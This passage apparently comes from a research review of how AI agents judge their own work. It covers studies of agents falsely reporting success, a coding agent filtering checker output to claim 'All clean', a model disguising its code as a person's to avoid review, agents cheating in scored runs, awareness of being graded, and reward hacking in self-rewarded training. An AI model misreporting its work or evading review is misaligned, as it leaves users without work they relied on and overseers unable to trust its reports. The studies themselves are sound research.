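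| Evaluator | Unhelpful changes accepted | Real improvements rejected | Highest sign-ups reached | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own claim | 100% | 0% | 95 | 77 |
| Stronger model | 40% | 37.5% | 100 | 87 |
| Simulated sign-ups | 0% (by rule) | 0% (by rule) | 113 | 113 |

The site started at about 33 sign-ups, so every version of the loop made progress overall. In the first run that relied on the agent's own claims, the agent removed two steps, rewrote the page around a clear button and then dropped a verification step. These three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added a line about satisfied customers, an email box and a testimonial. Each addition is standard marketing practice, but each lowered sign-ups, which ended at 91. The agent had claimed all six changes as improvements.

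The stronger judge accepted a smarter page header with a list of benefits, which reduced sign-ups by 23 because it made the page heavier. It also rejected two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16. The percentages come from very few cases, in which the judge accepted about 4 of 10 unhelpful changes and rejected about 3 of 8 improvements. A judge that picked nine of the 18 changes at random would do at least this well about one time in three, so the experiment does not show that the stronger judge could tell good changes from bad ones.

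A second task tested whether the judge was simply incompetent. Success meant meeting five written requirements that anyone could check by reading the site, such as having an email field, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The same judge accepted every change that met more of the requirements and rejected every change that did not. Half of the changes accepted by the loop that relied on the agent's own claims were still useless, although they did no harm in this task.

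The contrast is good evidence that the judge failed on the first task because it lacked information. It could work out how heavy a page was, but not how much weight the simulated visitors would tolerate, so the feedback could not show the failure. The agent claimed success every time, but it made each claim when it proposed the change, before anyone had measured the result. These forecasts show that the agent's confidence carried no information, but not that it saw a bad result and mistook it for a good one.

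Park and Choi also tested whether the loop with access to the sign-ups did better because the agent learned from the numbers. In three further runs, they told the agent only whether each change had been accepted. Final sign-ups averaged 110, close to the 113 when it saw the full figures, so most of the benefit seems to have come from rejecting bad changes.

The experiment has serious limits. It used one agent, one judge model and three runs per condition. Its designers wrote the formula for the simulated visitors and decided that heavier pages and longer texts would deter them. With a formula that rewarded testimonials, the agent would have been right more often. Real sign-ups also arrive slowly and vary by chance, so a rule that accepts only a measured rise would sometimes reject a good change. The formula also counted only sign-ups. When the agent removed email verification, the judge objected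 that this would only bring in unverified accounts. That objection was scored as an error, although many site owners would agree with it.

Park and Choi also changed the definition of their main measure, the share of accepted changes that brought no progress. Under their registered plan, only changes with an effect of exactly zero counted. By that definition the share is zero for every evaluator, because all the unhelpful changes accepted on the first task were harmful. They therefore counted harmful changes too, and report both versions. The new definition is more sensible, since accepting a harmful change is worse than accepting a useless one, but departing from the plan removes its protection against choosing a favourable measure.

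### Research with clear and unclear outcomes

The same difference between visible and hidden success affects attempts to automate research on AI safety. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents problems with a clear outcome. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Public tests exist for all ten. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

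(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. If a method achieves half of the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent could not offset a failure on one test with a success on another. Each agent also had to describe its method in writing before seeing any results, and could not edit the description afterwards.

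For all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved results on another test that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

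Some agents tried to pass off failures as successes even when the scoring was clear. The team monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4 per cent that involved cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and others hid a step that broke the rules. The checks caught these cases because there was a definite score and set of rules to check against.

Much research has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could go wrong even if the AI systems doing it are not trying to deceive anyone. Their work could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, leaving everyone confident in an unsafe system. This is an argument about what could happen, and it depends on how well anyone can judge such work.

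In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured one part of that ability by showing models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asking which proposal in each pair was better. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark kept only the judgements they were strongly confident in. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them on 60 per cent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for a human expert. Guessing would score 50 per cent, give or take about 5 points on 92 pairs, so the model did only slightly better than chance.

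These results fit the idea that models do much better research when they can use a score to check whether they have succeeded. They are not a controlled comparison, because one study had models produce methods, while *TASTE* had them choose between other people's proposals rather than judge their own work. *TASTE* also measures agreement with experts, and nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which would have worked. One reader of the authors' forum post objected that the experts seemed to have had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the model had used little computation, so neither had given a considered opinion.

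### Hindsight bias and knowledge of later events

Information a model has learned about past events can also distort its judgments of them. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models economic data from single months between 2005 and 2026, as statisticians had published it at the time, and asked them to predict how the stock market would move. Jia compared how often they predicted a fall in crisis months, such as October 2008, and in calm months.

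If a model uses only the data, adding the date should make no difference. Adding it made forecasts more pessimistic for crisis months relative to calm ones in all six of the 2026 models and four of the five from 2025. None of the three 2024 models that Jia could measure showed a clear effect. When Jia attached false dates to the data, the pessimism largely followed the false date, so a model could forecast a crash from calm figures that carried a crisis date. The models were using knowledge of the period from their training to make the forecasts.

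Despite the benchmark's name, this differs from hindsight bias, which distorts people's view of their own foresight. The closest parallel is with Fischhoff's students, who could not set a known outcome aside. But the students also misjudged how likely the outcome had looked beforehand, while Jia's models made no earlier forecast and were not asked what they would have expected.

Fischhoff's design would work for models. An experimenter could describe an invented event, state the outcome in only half of the conversations, and ask in all of them how likely that outcome had been. Real events would be riskier, because a model whose training data included the outcome would predict it accurately even in conversations that don't state it. Jia's results suggest that developers' stated knowledge cutoffs are only a rough guide. For most of the models, knowledge of events seemed to end some months before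 the stated cutoff, but for one it seemed to extend a month past it.

An agent can reread its original forecast while it is still in the conversation. If a summary replaces the early part of a long conversation, the agent may have to reconstruct what it expected, as people do, and could then show the same memory version of hindsight bias.

### Weighing the causes

Familiarity with its own text probably gives a model some advantage, and part of that advantage is a real difference in performance. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* by Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote passages in languages such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated each passage into English, and the model that had written it graded the translations. On average, each model ranked itself first. When an independent program did the grading, the models still tended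 to do better on their own passages than on others', so part of the advantage came from being better at translating text in their own style. Grading their own translations increased the advantage. For Claude Opus 4, the advantage grew from about a tenth of a rank to more than half a rank.

But familiarity explains little of the result for software patches. GPT-5's patches were just as familiar to it in a new conversation, where it judged them almost perfectly. The difference was the patch's position in the conversation, which suggests something like commitment. A model that has just offered a patch as the answer tends to keep treating it as the answer. This may just be consistency, since in most of the text that models learn from, people who present a solution do not immediately call it wrong. Familiarity may still contribute, because the effect was much weaker for patches written by another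 model.

Shared blind spots are the best explanation for most of what earlier studies called self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges erred on questions they could not answer themselves, and usually favoured other models' mistakes nearly as often as their own. The tendency of GPT and Claude judges to favour their own families is harder to explain, because related models may write in a similar style or may have learned the same mistakes.

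A lack of information best explains the stronger judge's errors on the sign-up page, which disappeared when success was visible. It does not explain the errors of the loop that trusted the agent's own claims. That loop kept accepting useless changes even when anyone could have checked the requirements, because nothing in it compared the claims with the page.

The causes need different tests. Moving the work to a new conversation would reveal commitment, and giving it to an unrelated model would reveal a blind spot the two models don't share. With either test, the judge still would not have learned that the site was losing six sign-ups because of a testimonial.

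## Records of AI agents that report success after failing

Outside controlled experiments like those on patches and sign-up pages, agents usually say whether they succeeded in the last message of a task, and researchers can use the logs to count how often they are wrong. False success is an agent's claim that a task is done when the state of the system shows that it is not. For example, an airline's AI agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. Unlike a crash or a refusal, a false success gives nobody a reason to investigate.

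### Customer-service and app tasks

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) counted false successes in two collections of logs. The first contains 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which eight models handled requests for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. A program compared each system's final state with the required state and found 1,730 failures. The second comes from agents that wrote code to operate personal apps, such as payment and music apps. Advani analysed 1,879 runs in which these agents failed and left an explicit verdict.

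Advani sorted the failed conversations by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" as an admission of failure. Advani classed messages with both or neither as unclear. A person checked 200 of the messages labelled as claims or admissions and agreed with 91.5 per cent of the labels. The app tasks did not need this sorting because the agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database.

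| Tasks | Failures | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecoms | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| Personal apps | 1,879 | 75.8% | 24.2% | – |

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent could change the records. In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer could also check the result, which may explain why false success was so rare there. But Advani had only one such domain, with 15 false successes, and it differs from the others in other ways.

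The 76 per cent figure for the app tasks leaves out 1,042 runs in which the same kinds of agent stopped without giving a verdict. If all of those runs failed, the figure falls to 49 per cent. Advani also excluded two agent designs that recorded "success" 2,602 times and never recorded "fail", whatever had happened, so their reports involved no judgement of the result.

The models tested in the app tasks, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now very old, and newer models have also replaced those tested in the conversations. Among the models in the conversations, the share of failures with a false claim of success ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model wrote long chains of thought, but used them to argue that an action should have worked rather than to check whether it had.

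Advani also tested whether five language model judges could catch the false successes by reading the conversations. The best result was an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the task was complete. Giving them the full task specification did not improve on the best result.

Simple classifiers that look only at the words and short phrases in a conversation did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks they had not trained on. If a company could review one conversation in ten, the classifier would find 72 per cent of the false successes and the best judge 13 per cent, although half of the classifier's alarms would be false. The classifiers had the advantage of training on labelled examples from the same benchmark. When they trained on airline conversations and were tested on retail ones, or the reverse, they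 scored between 0.66 and 0.70, only slightly above the best judge.

The even larger gap on the app tasks, where a classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54, is misleading. Every run in the test had failed, and the judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would have answered no every time and scored 0.5, the same as guessing. The classifier had learned to distinguish agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure, which is easier than finding false claims among true ones.

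### Robots that declared unfinished tasks complete

Counts like Advani's do not establish whether the agents had evidence of their failures. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated robot arms and 30 tasks, such as setting a table or lining up dominoes to topple onto a bell. They compared Anthropic's agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, with OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra. The agents saw camera images and decided when to declare a task done or give up. A separate program scored the physical result, and the agents did not see the score.

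Each agent had 390 episodes in this part of the study. Claude Code failed in 117 episodes and declared 96 of those (82.1 per cent) complete. Codex failed in 110 and declared 78 of those (70.9 per cent) complete.

The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra, in a new conversation, the last camera images that the agent had received before each claim. It recognized the failure in 70.2 per cent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 per cent of Codex's, and accepted more than 95 per cent of each agent's true claims. The agents had received new images after every movement, but they made most of their false claims without looking again.

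This is the outsider's test for telling the three explanations apart. In most of these cases the feedback did show the failure, so the agent must have misread it, ignored it or misreported it. The evidence is strongest for Codex, because the outsider was the same model. As with the software patches, a model in a new conversation identified what it had missed while doing the work.

The percentages apply only to 23 tasks, which the researchers chose because the final images usually show the outcome. They left out six others, such as playing a tune or identifying an acid, because one image often can't show whether the agent succeeded. Unclear feedback would probably explain a larger share of the false claims if all the tasks were included.

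One of Codex's reports is also evidence that it was not hiding its failure. Codex declared the domino task done but mentioned that "one blue domino fell during handling". The outsider pointed out that the chain could not reach the bell with this domino lying flat, so Codex had disclosed the fact that made its claim false. It may not have realized that the fallen domino mattered, or it may have used the "done" command simply to end the episode.

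### Why the share of failures can mislead

The rate was even higher on desktop tasks. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) gave 361 of them to an agent built on the model Qwen3.7-Plus. The agent failed 71 and claimed success in 64 of those, or 90 per cent. It never declared a failure, although it had a command for doing so.

An agent could reach such a figure while seldom misreading its results. Suppose each try at a task works half the time. The agent then checks the result and is wrong one time in ten, whether the try worked or not. Whenever it thinks it has failed, it starts again. The chance that it stops after any given try is

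0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

and the chance that it stops after a try that failed is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. One episode in ten therefore ends in failure, and all of those end with a claim of success, because the agent would have tried again after any failure it recognized. Its false-success rate is 100 per cent, but its misreading rate, the q in Rabin and Schrag's model, is only 10 per cent.

The share of failures that end in a false claim therefore depends partly on how readily an agent gives up and how soon it runs out of time. This share can rise even when the number of false claims falls. When Bai and colleagues let Claude Code combine several movements and checks in one program, its false claims fell from 27 to 19 in 90 episodes, but their share of failures rose from 71 to 86 per cent because total failures fell by a larger proportion.

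Someone deciding whether to believe a claim needs to know how many claims are false. Both robot agents claimed every real success, so if f is the share of episodes that fail and s is the share of failures with a false claim, the share of claims that are false is

fs / (fs + 1 − f)

For Claude Code, with f = 0.30 and s = 0.82, this is 26 per cent. For Codex it is 22 per cent.

In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) required a more explicit verdict from agents controlling a simulated two-armed robot. The agents made three attempts at each of 25 tasks. To end an attempt, an agent had to write a report and state whether it had succeeded. Attempts that ran out of time or commands before that point usually have no verdict. The table covers the three best-performing combinations of a model and the software that runs it.

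| Model and software | Failures | Claimed success | Admitted failure | No verdict | False claims among failures with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 20 | 3 | 14 | 3 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5, researchers' software | 38 | 13 | 14 | 11 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 41 | 11 | 12 | 18 | 48% |

False claims made up 15 per cent of all failures for GPT-6 Astra, and 34 and 27 per cent for the two versions of Opus 5. The difference between the Opus versions disappears when attempts without a verdict are excluded. GPT-6 Astra seems better at reporting failure, but the numbers are small and the attempts repeat the same 25 scenes. Claude Sonnet 5 made only one false claim, but 70 of its 75 attempts ended without a verdict, so the low count is not evidence of honesty.

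GPT-6 Astra's 15 per cent in *CodeActionBench* is far below its 71 per cent in *RUIBench*. The two benchmarks used different tasks and cameras, and agents also had different ways to admit failure. An agent in *CodeActionBench* could finish and answer no, while an agent in *RUIBench* had to choose between "done" and giving up. Neither may accurately describe an attempt in which the agent placed most of its dominoes. Nobody has varied only the reporting options to see how much they matter.

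Across the table's three combinations, the agents called a failure a success 27 times and a success a failure twice. This imbalance could arise without any preference for good news, because an agent that wrongly thinks it has failed can keep working, while one that wrongly thinks it has succeeded stops.

Some agents complete a task without recognizing that they have. In *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), two older models each reached the required state in about 40 per cent of 1,000 simulated household tasks. Doubao-Seed-1.8 also reported this correctly in 37 per cent of the tasks, but InternVL3.5-38B did so in only 17 per cent, often because it ran out of steps before reporting. The agents saw only pictures from their own viewpoint and got no signal that an action had worked, so the feedback may have been too limited.

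### What coding agents overstate

An agent can also complete part of a job and describe the whole job inaccurately. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations between software developers and agents. They looked for cases where a user disputed an agent's claim and the agent then admitted the problem. They checked each claim against the record of the work and sorted 339 claims into four kinds.

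| Kind of error | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Reporting "Done" when the work has not reached its destination |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | Counting 14 outstanding tasks when there are ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | Naming a cause that no test has isolated |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Citing a health check of an older version |

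The agents most often overstated success by claiming that work was complete when a required part was missing. They also claimed that software would work under conditions it did not handle, or treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some claims contained more than one kind of error.

In one case, an agent had to update a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into a software project. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests, all of which passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But the pull request drew on a contributor's separate copy of the project, and the agent had uploaded its work to the main copy. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent first tried uploading under a different name, which changed nothing. It then found the mistake, uploaded the work to the contributor's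 copy and confirmed that the pull request had changed.

The agent had read its tests correctly. They showed that the code worked but could not show where the code had gone. The agent could easily have found the failure by looking at the pull request. In another case, the agent limited its own feedback by filtering the output of a code-checking program to keep only lines that contained the word "Checked". It reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. Neither case fits neatly into the three explanations, because the agent did not misread the feedback it had but was responsible for having so little.

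The 339 claims include only errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Users may notice a feature that doesn't work more readily than a wrong technical explanation, which could inflate the share of overstated success. To estimate how common such errors are, Yang and colleagues checked a separate sample of 435 work reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37 per cent. "Unfaithful" includes claims that went beyond the evidence, even if they could have been true, so the share of reports with a definitely false claim may be lower. The conversations also come from developers who chose to publish their logs, so they may not represent companies' private projects.

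### Developers' own measurements

Before releasing their models, AI companies test how honestly the models report on their work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, includes tests of whether the model reports flawed results uncritically and whether it summarizes code honestly. Anthropic groups these with tests for lazy investigation and overconfidence under the heading of diligence, and puts tests for honesty and made-up facts in a separate group.

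The card also gives examples of Mythos 5 falling short of human researchers. The model reported that a production release was healthy without checking enough, and said it had tested work end to end when it had not. In another case, it tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review. Carelessness could explain the first two reports, but the attempt to avoid a review was deceptive. The examples do not show how often this happens.

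Newer Claude models do not always behave better than older ones. In Anthropic's overall behaviour tests, which cover much more than reports of finished work, Mythos 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview and better than all earlier Claude models. A model may also score better on such tests if it recognizes them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 fairly often reasoned about being graded, sometimes without saying so, and that suppressing this awareness changed how it communicated in coding tasks.

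OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding-agent tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure does not separate false claims of completion from other misbehaviour, so it cannot be compared with Anthropic's tests. The two robot studies compare the companies' models more directly. In both, GPT-6 Astra made false claims after a smaller share of its failures than the Claude model did, but the models ran in different software, which may account for some of the difference.

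### Misjudgement, habit or deception

The same log can often fit an agent that misjudged its result, one that ended the task by habit, or one that meant to mislead. In one failed desktop task, the agent wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible," and then claimed to have finished. It had clearly noticed the problem, but that does not prove it meant to mislead, and Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception. The agent never used the failure command in about 9,100 calls, so it may simply have been in the habit of ending every task with the same command. Training that rewarded claims of success could produce such a habit.

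Signs of doubt in an agent's reasoning do not prove that it knew it had failed. Kumar and colleagues searched for phrases such as "not working" and "going in circles", and found them in 83 per cent of failures but also in 45 per cent of successes. An agent that runs into trouble may well recover, or wrongly believe that it has.

The absence of such signs is becoming less reassuring. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better able to control what it writes there. Researchers can get further evidence from a model's internal activity. Anthropic's analyses of Mythos 5's internal activity indicate that when the model takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, it is aware that they are transgressive. The same method might reveal whether a model that falsely claims to have finished a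 task internally represents it as unfinished.

A simpler experiment could help separate habit from misjudgement. Researchers could let some agents end a task as usual and ask others just before the end whether the required result exists, yes or no. If agents falsely report success out of habit, those that are asked should admit more failures, but if they misjudge the result, they should still answer yes. GPT-6 Astra's low rate of false claims in *CodeActionBench* fits the habit explanation, but the robot studies differed in too many other ways to attribute that low rate to the question.

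A false report of success also doesn't prove that the agent lost a chance to learn. An agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so wrongly judging that it succeeded can harm the current task only by making it stop too soon, and more tries might not have helped. When Bai and colleagues added automatic checks that detected failed actions and tried to correct them, only 2 of 32 corrections rescued a failed grasp.

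A false verdict can do more lasting harm if later work relies on it. One of the coding agents in Yang and colleagues' study added four items to a list of six outstanding tasks and recorded a total of 14. The user questioned the number, and the agent corrected it in the project's status file. Without the correction, the next agent to consult the file would have started from the wrong total. Dealing with a disputed claim typically took three more user messages. The study has no comparable record of what happened after errors that nobody noticed.

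## Experiments with models that revise or train on their own verdicts

A user could correct the wrong total that a coding agent wrote in a project's status file, but a mistaken verdict is harder to undo once developers have trained the model on it. Developers still build self-critique loops, in which a model's verdicts on its own work guide its revisions or training, because correct answers are expensive to collect and many tasks have none.

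In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish verdicts that help a fixed model choose or refine an answer from verdicts used to train a model. If a fixed model wrongly approves a bad essay, the user gets one bad essay, but training on the same verdict makes the model more likely to write such essays.

### Loops that only revise an answer

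In the simplest loop, a model answers a question, criticizes its answer and writes a new one. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) tested this with models that are now very old. Without outside feedback, the models struggled to correct their reasoning, and their accuracy sometimes fell. Some earlier experiments had reported gains, but the experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

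Revision can lower accuracy even if a model repairs mistakes far more readily than it makes new ones. Suppose it corrects 30 per cent of its wrong answers and spoils 5 per cent of its right ones. If a is its accuracy before revising, the change is

0.30 × (1 − a) − 0.05 × a

A model that starts at 50 per cent gains 12.5 points, while one that starts at 90 per cent loses 1.5 because it has few mistakes to fix and many right answers to spoil.

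In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan and colleagues had one model play both author and marker, with the author revising an essay after each round of comments. The marker's scores rose over the rounds, but human ratings did not keep up. The model's weights never changed, so the author must have been adapting to the marker within the conversation. The gap between the two ratings depended partly on how much of the conversation the two roles shared, which fits the later finding that models judge their software patches better in a new conversation.

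Many newer models check and revise their work in the chain of thought without a separate request. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) attribute DeepSeek-R1's "aha moments", when it stops to reconsider its approach, to reinforcement learning that rewarded its final results. When the reward depends on matching true answers, training favours revision habits that tend to produce correct answers. The older models may have lacked these habits. Newer models still don't revise reliably. For example, the robot agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra made most of their false claims of success without looking again.

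### How a model trains on its own verdicts

Self-rewarded training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The model judges the answers, or a program counts how often each one occurs.
3. The training program gives the preferred answers a higher reward.
4. The program adjusts the weights to make answers like these more likely, and the updated model moves on to the next questions.

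Anthropic introduced constitutional training in 2022. The model criticizes and revises its own answers using a list of principles written by people, then trains on the revisions. Later it judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and its preferences supply the reward.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had a model score its own answers to instructions, then trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answers over its lowest-scoring ones. The improved model then wrote and scored the next batch. For mathematics, developers often use majority voting, which needs no written judgement. The training program treats the model's most common answer as correct and rewards every answer that matches it.

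### Rewarding the most common answer

Suppose a model tries each of 100 problems many times. Half of all its answers are right, and its most common answer is right on 60 of the problems. On those 60, it gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. On the other 40, it gives the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time and the right one 20 per cent of the time. If training makes the model always give the answer that was most common at the start, the results are:

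| | 60 problems with a right majority | 40 problems with a wrong majority | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 70% | 20% | 50% |
| Accuracy after training | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Self-assigned reward before training | 70% | 60% | 66% |
| Self-assigned reward after training | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy rises by 10 points, because the model gains 18 points on the problems with a right majority and loses 8 on the others. The reward rises by 34 points to its maximum, so a developer who saw only the reward would think the model had solved every problem. Taking a vote among the original model's answers would also have scored 60 per cent. Training has therefore made each answer as good as the vote, but the model still fails every problem that the vote got wrong.

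Zhang and colleagues state the general result as a proposition about model collapse. If training rewards the majority answer to a question, the probability of the initially most likely answer approaches 1. If that answer is wrong, the model ends up giving it with full confidence and receiving full reward. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task better.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a similar result and show how each update contributes to it. Let p be the share of the model's answers that match the majority. If the model fully adapts to one round of rewards, the new share is

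pw / (pw + 1 − p)

where w is greater than 1 and depends on how far the developers let the model move from its previous version. Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by w. With w = 2, a wrong answer that starts at 60 per cent rises to 75 per cent after one update, 86 per cent after two and 99.9 per cent after ten. The right answer, which started at 20 per cent, has by then fallen to about 0.03 per cent. If the model writes eight answers per problem, the chance that even one is right is about 1 in 400, and a single right answer would lose the vote anyway. Real training takes smaller steps, so it needs more of them. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its title from this kind of failure.

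The proof by He and colleagues assumes that the majority answer never changes during training. To see what happens in practice, they trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately on each of 25 mathematics problems. The reward favoured answers to which the model itself assigned a high probability. In 22 of the 25 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether it was right or wrong. In the other three, the preferred answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

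### Early gains and later collapse

The early gains from self-rewarded training can match those from training on true answers. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on 500 competition mathematics problems. Their method, which also uses no true answers, rewards answers whose intermediate steps consistently point towards the final result.

| Model | Before training | Vote among four answers, no training | Trained on majority votes | Trained on consistent steps | Trained on true answers |
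|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.0% | 49.6% | 51.0% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.6% | 66.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 78.4% | 78.2% |

The three kinds of training differ by at most 0.8 points, or four problems, which is too little to show that any of them is best. Taking a vote among four answers also achieves most of the gain over the untrained model.

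The worked example predicts that accuracy will rise to about 60 per cent and stay there. But when He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems, its accuracy on separate tests rose and then fell, while the self-assigned reward kept rising. They tried five kinds of self-assigned reward and many training settings, and nearly all eventually failed. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 updates. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the words in an answer, which led to very short answers because every extra word lowers the product. Rewards that averaged the model's certainty over the words led to repetition.

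The model remained stable for 600 updates when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. In one experiment, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. The model settled on its wrong answers to those problems but still improved on other tests, presumably because training also strengthened general habits that happened to be good.

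*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains why more problems can make collapse more likely. In its model, each problem has two possible answers, and the learner's preference on a problem is the sum of a part specific to that problem and a tendency shared by all problems, such as favoring a particular number. With N problems, each specific part receives only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared tendency receives some from every problem. If the shared tendency grows fast enough, it overrides the specific preferences, and the learner gives the same answer to every problem. Voting among the learner's own answers cannot detect this, because a learner that always answers "0" produces answers that always agree.

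By Ding's formula, collapse begins at about

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

problems. Here δ is the size of the chance imbalance that starts the process, and λ is the strength of the shared tendency. G measures how long the learner stays undecided, and it reaches zero if the learner already gives its preferred answers about 79 per cent of the time. For example, let δ be 0.01 and λ be 0.3. A learner that gives its preferred answers 62 per cent of the time would collapse with about 100 problems, but one that starts at 75 per cent could train on almost 2,000.

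Ding also tested the explanation in a small neural network. Removing the shared tendency prevented collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism in that network. Measurements taken before training could rank runs by risk, but they predicted whether a run would collapse no better than always guessing that it would. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding the danger than for choosing a safe number of problems.

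Models with better initial judgement seem to last longer when trained on their own majority votes. He and colleagues trained seven models this way until fewer than 1 per cent of the rewards were correct, which took between 14 and 195 updates. The models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training on true answers.

### Asking a model whether its answer is correct

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) showed a judge the problem and the full solution, including the reasoning, which majority voting does not use, and asked, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the judge would answer "Yes". In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base was both the model being trained and the judge.

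The model's accuracy on grade-school word problems rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent, almost exactly as it did when Rentschler and Roberts trained it on the true answers. Part of the gain may come from learning the required answer format, but the judge's verdicts clearly contained useful information.

When Rentschler and Roberts continued the training for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model filled its solutions with stock assertions that logic allowed no other answer, or repeated the final answer many times. They suggest that these assertions raised the reward because the judge tends to agree with whatever it reads.

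Rentschler and Roberts tried a panel of judges, averaging the verdicts of the model itself and three models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model learned to use phrases that most of the judges approved. Averaging reduces errors that differ from judge to judge, but it can't remove an error they share.

Training worked much better when Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the correct answers to a small share of the problems before asking for its verdicts. Accuracy remained stable when they did this for 10 per cent of the problems. With only 1 per cent, it declined slightly but did not collapse.

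They suggest that the true answers anchor the judge's idea of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help explain why so few true answers are enough. Suppose a judge that can't see the true answer gives a wrong solution with stock phrases a 99 per cent chance of "Yes", and a correct solution without them 90 per cent. The wrong solution's reward is then higher by ln(0.99/0.90), or about 0.095. Suppose that when the judge can see the true answer, the wrong solution's chance falls to 0.01 per cent and the correct one's rises to 99 per cent. The wrong solution's reward is then lower by ln(0.99/0.0001), or 9.2. Over 100 problems with one true answer among them, the phrases gain 99 × 0.095 = 9.4 and lose 9.2, so one checked problem cancels nearly all of their advantage. If the reward were the probability itself, they would gain 8.9 and lose only 1.0.

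These probabilities are invented, and Rentschler and Roberts did not test other forms of reward. The evidence for the stabilizing effect also comes from one small model and one set of easy problems. Developers cannot use this method where nobody has a true answer to even 1 per cent of the questions, as with many essays or research proposals.

### Praise in the output and stories written for a rubric

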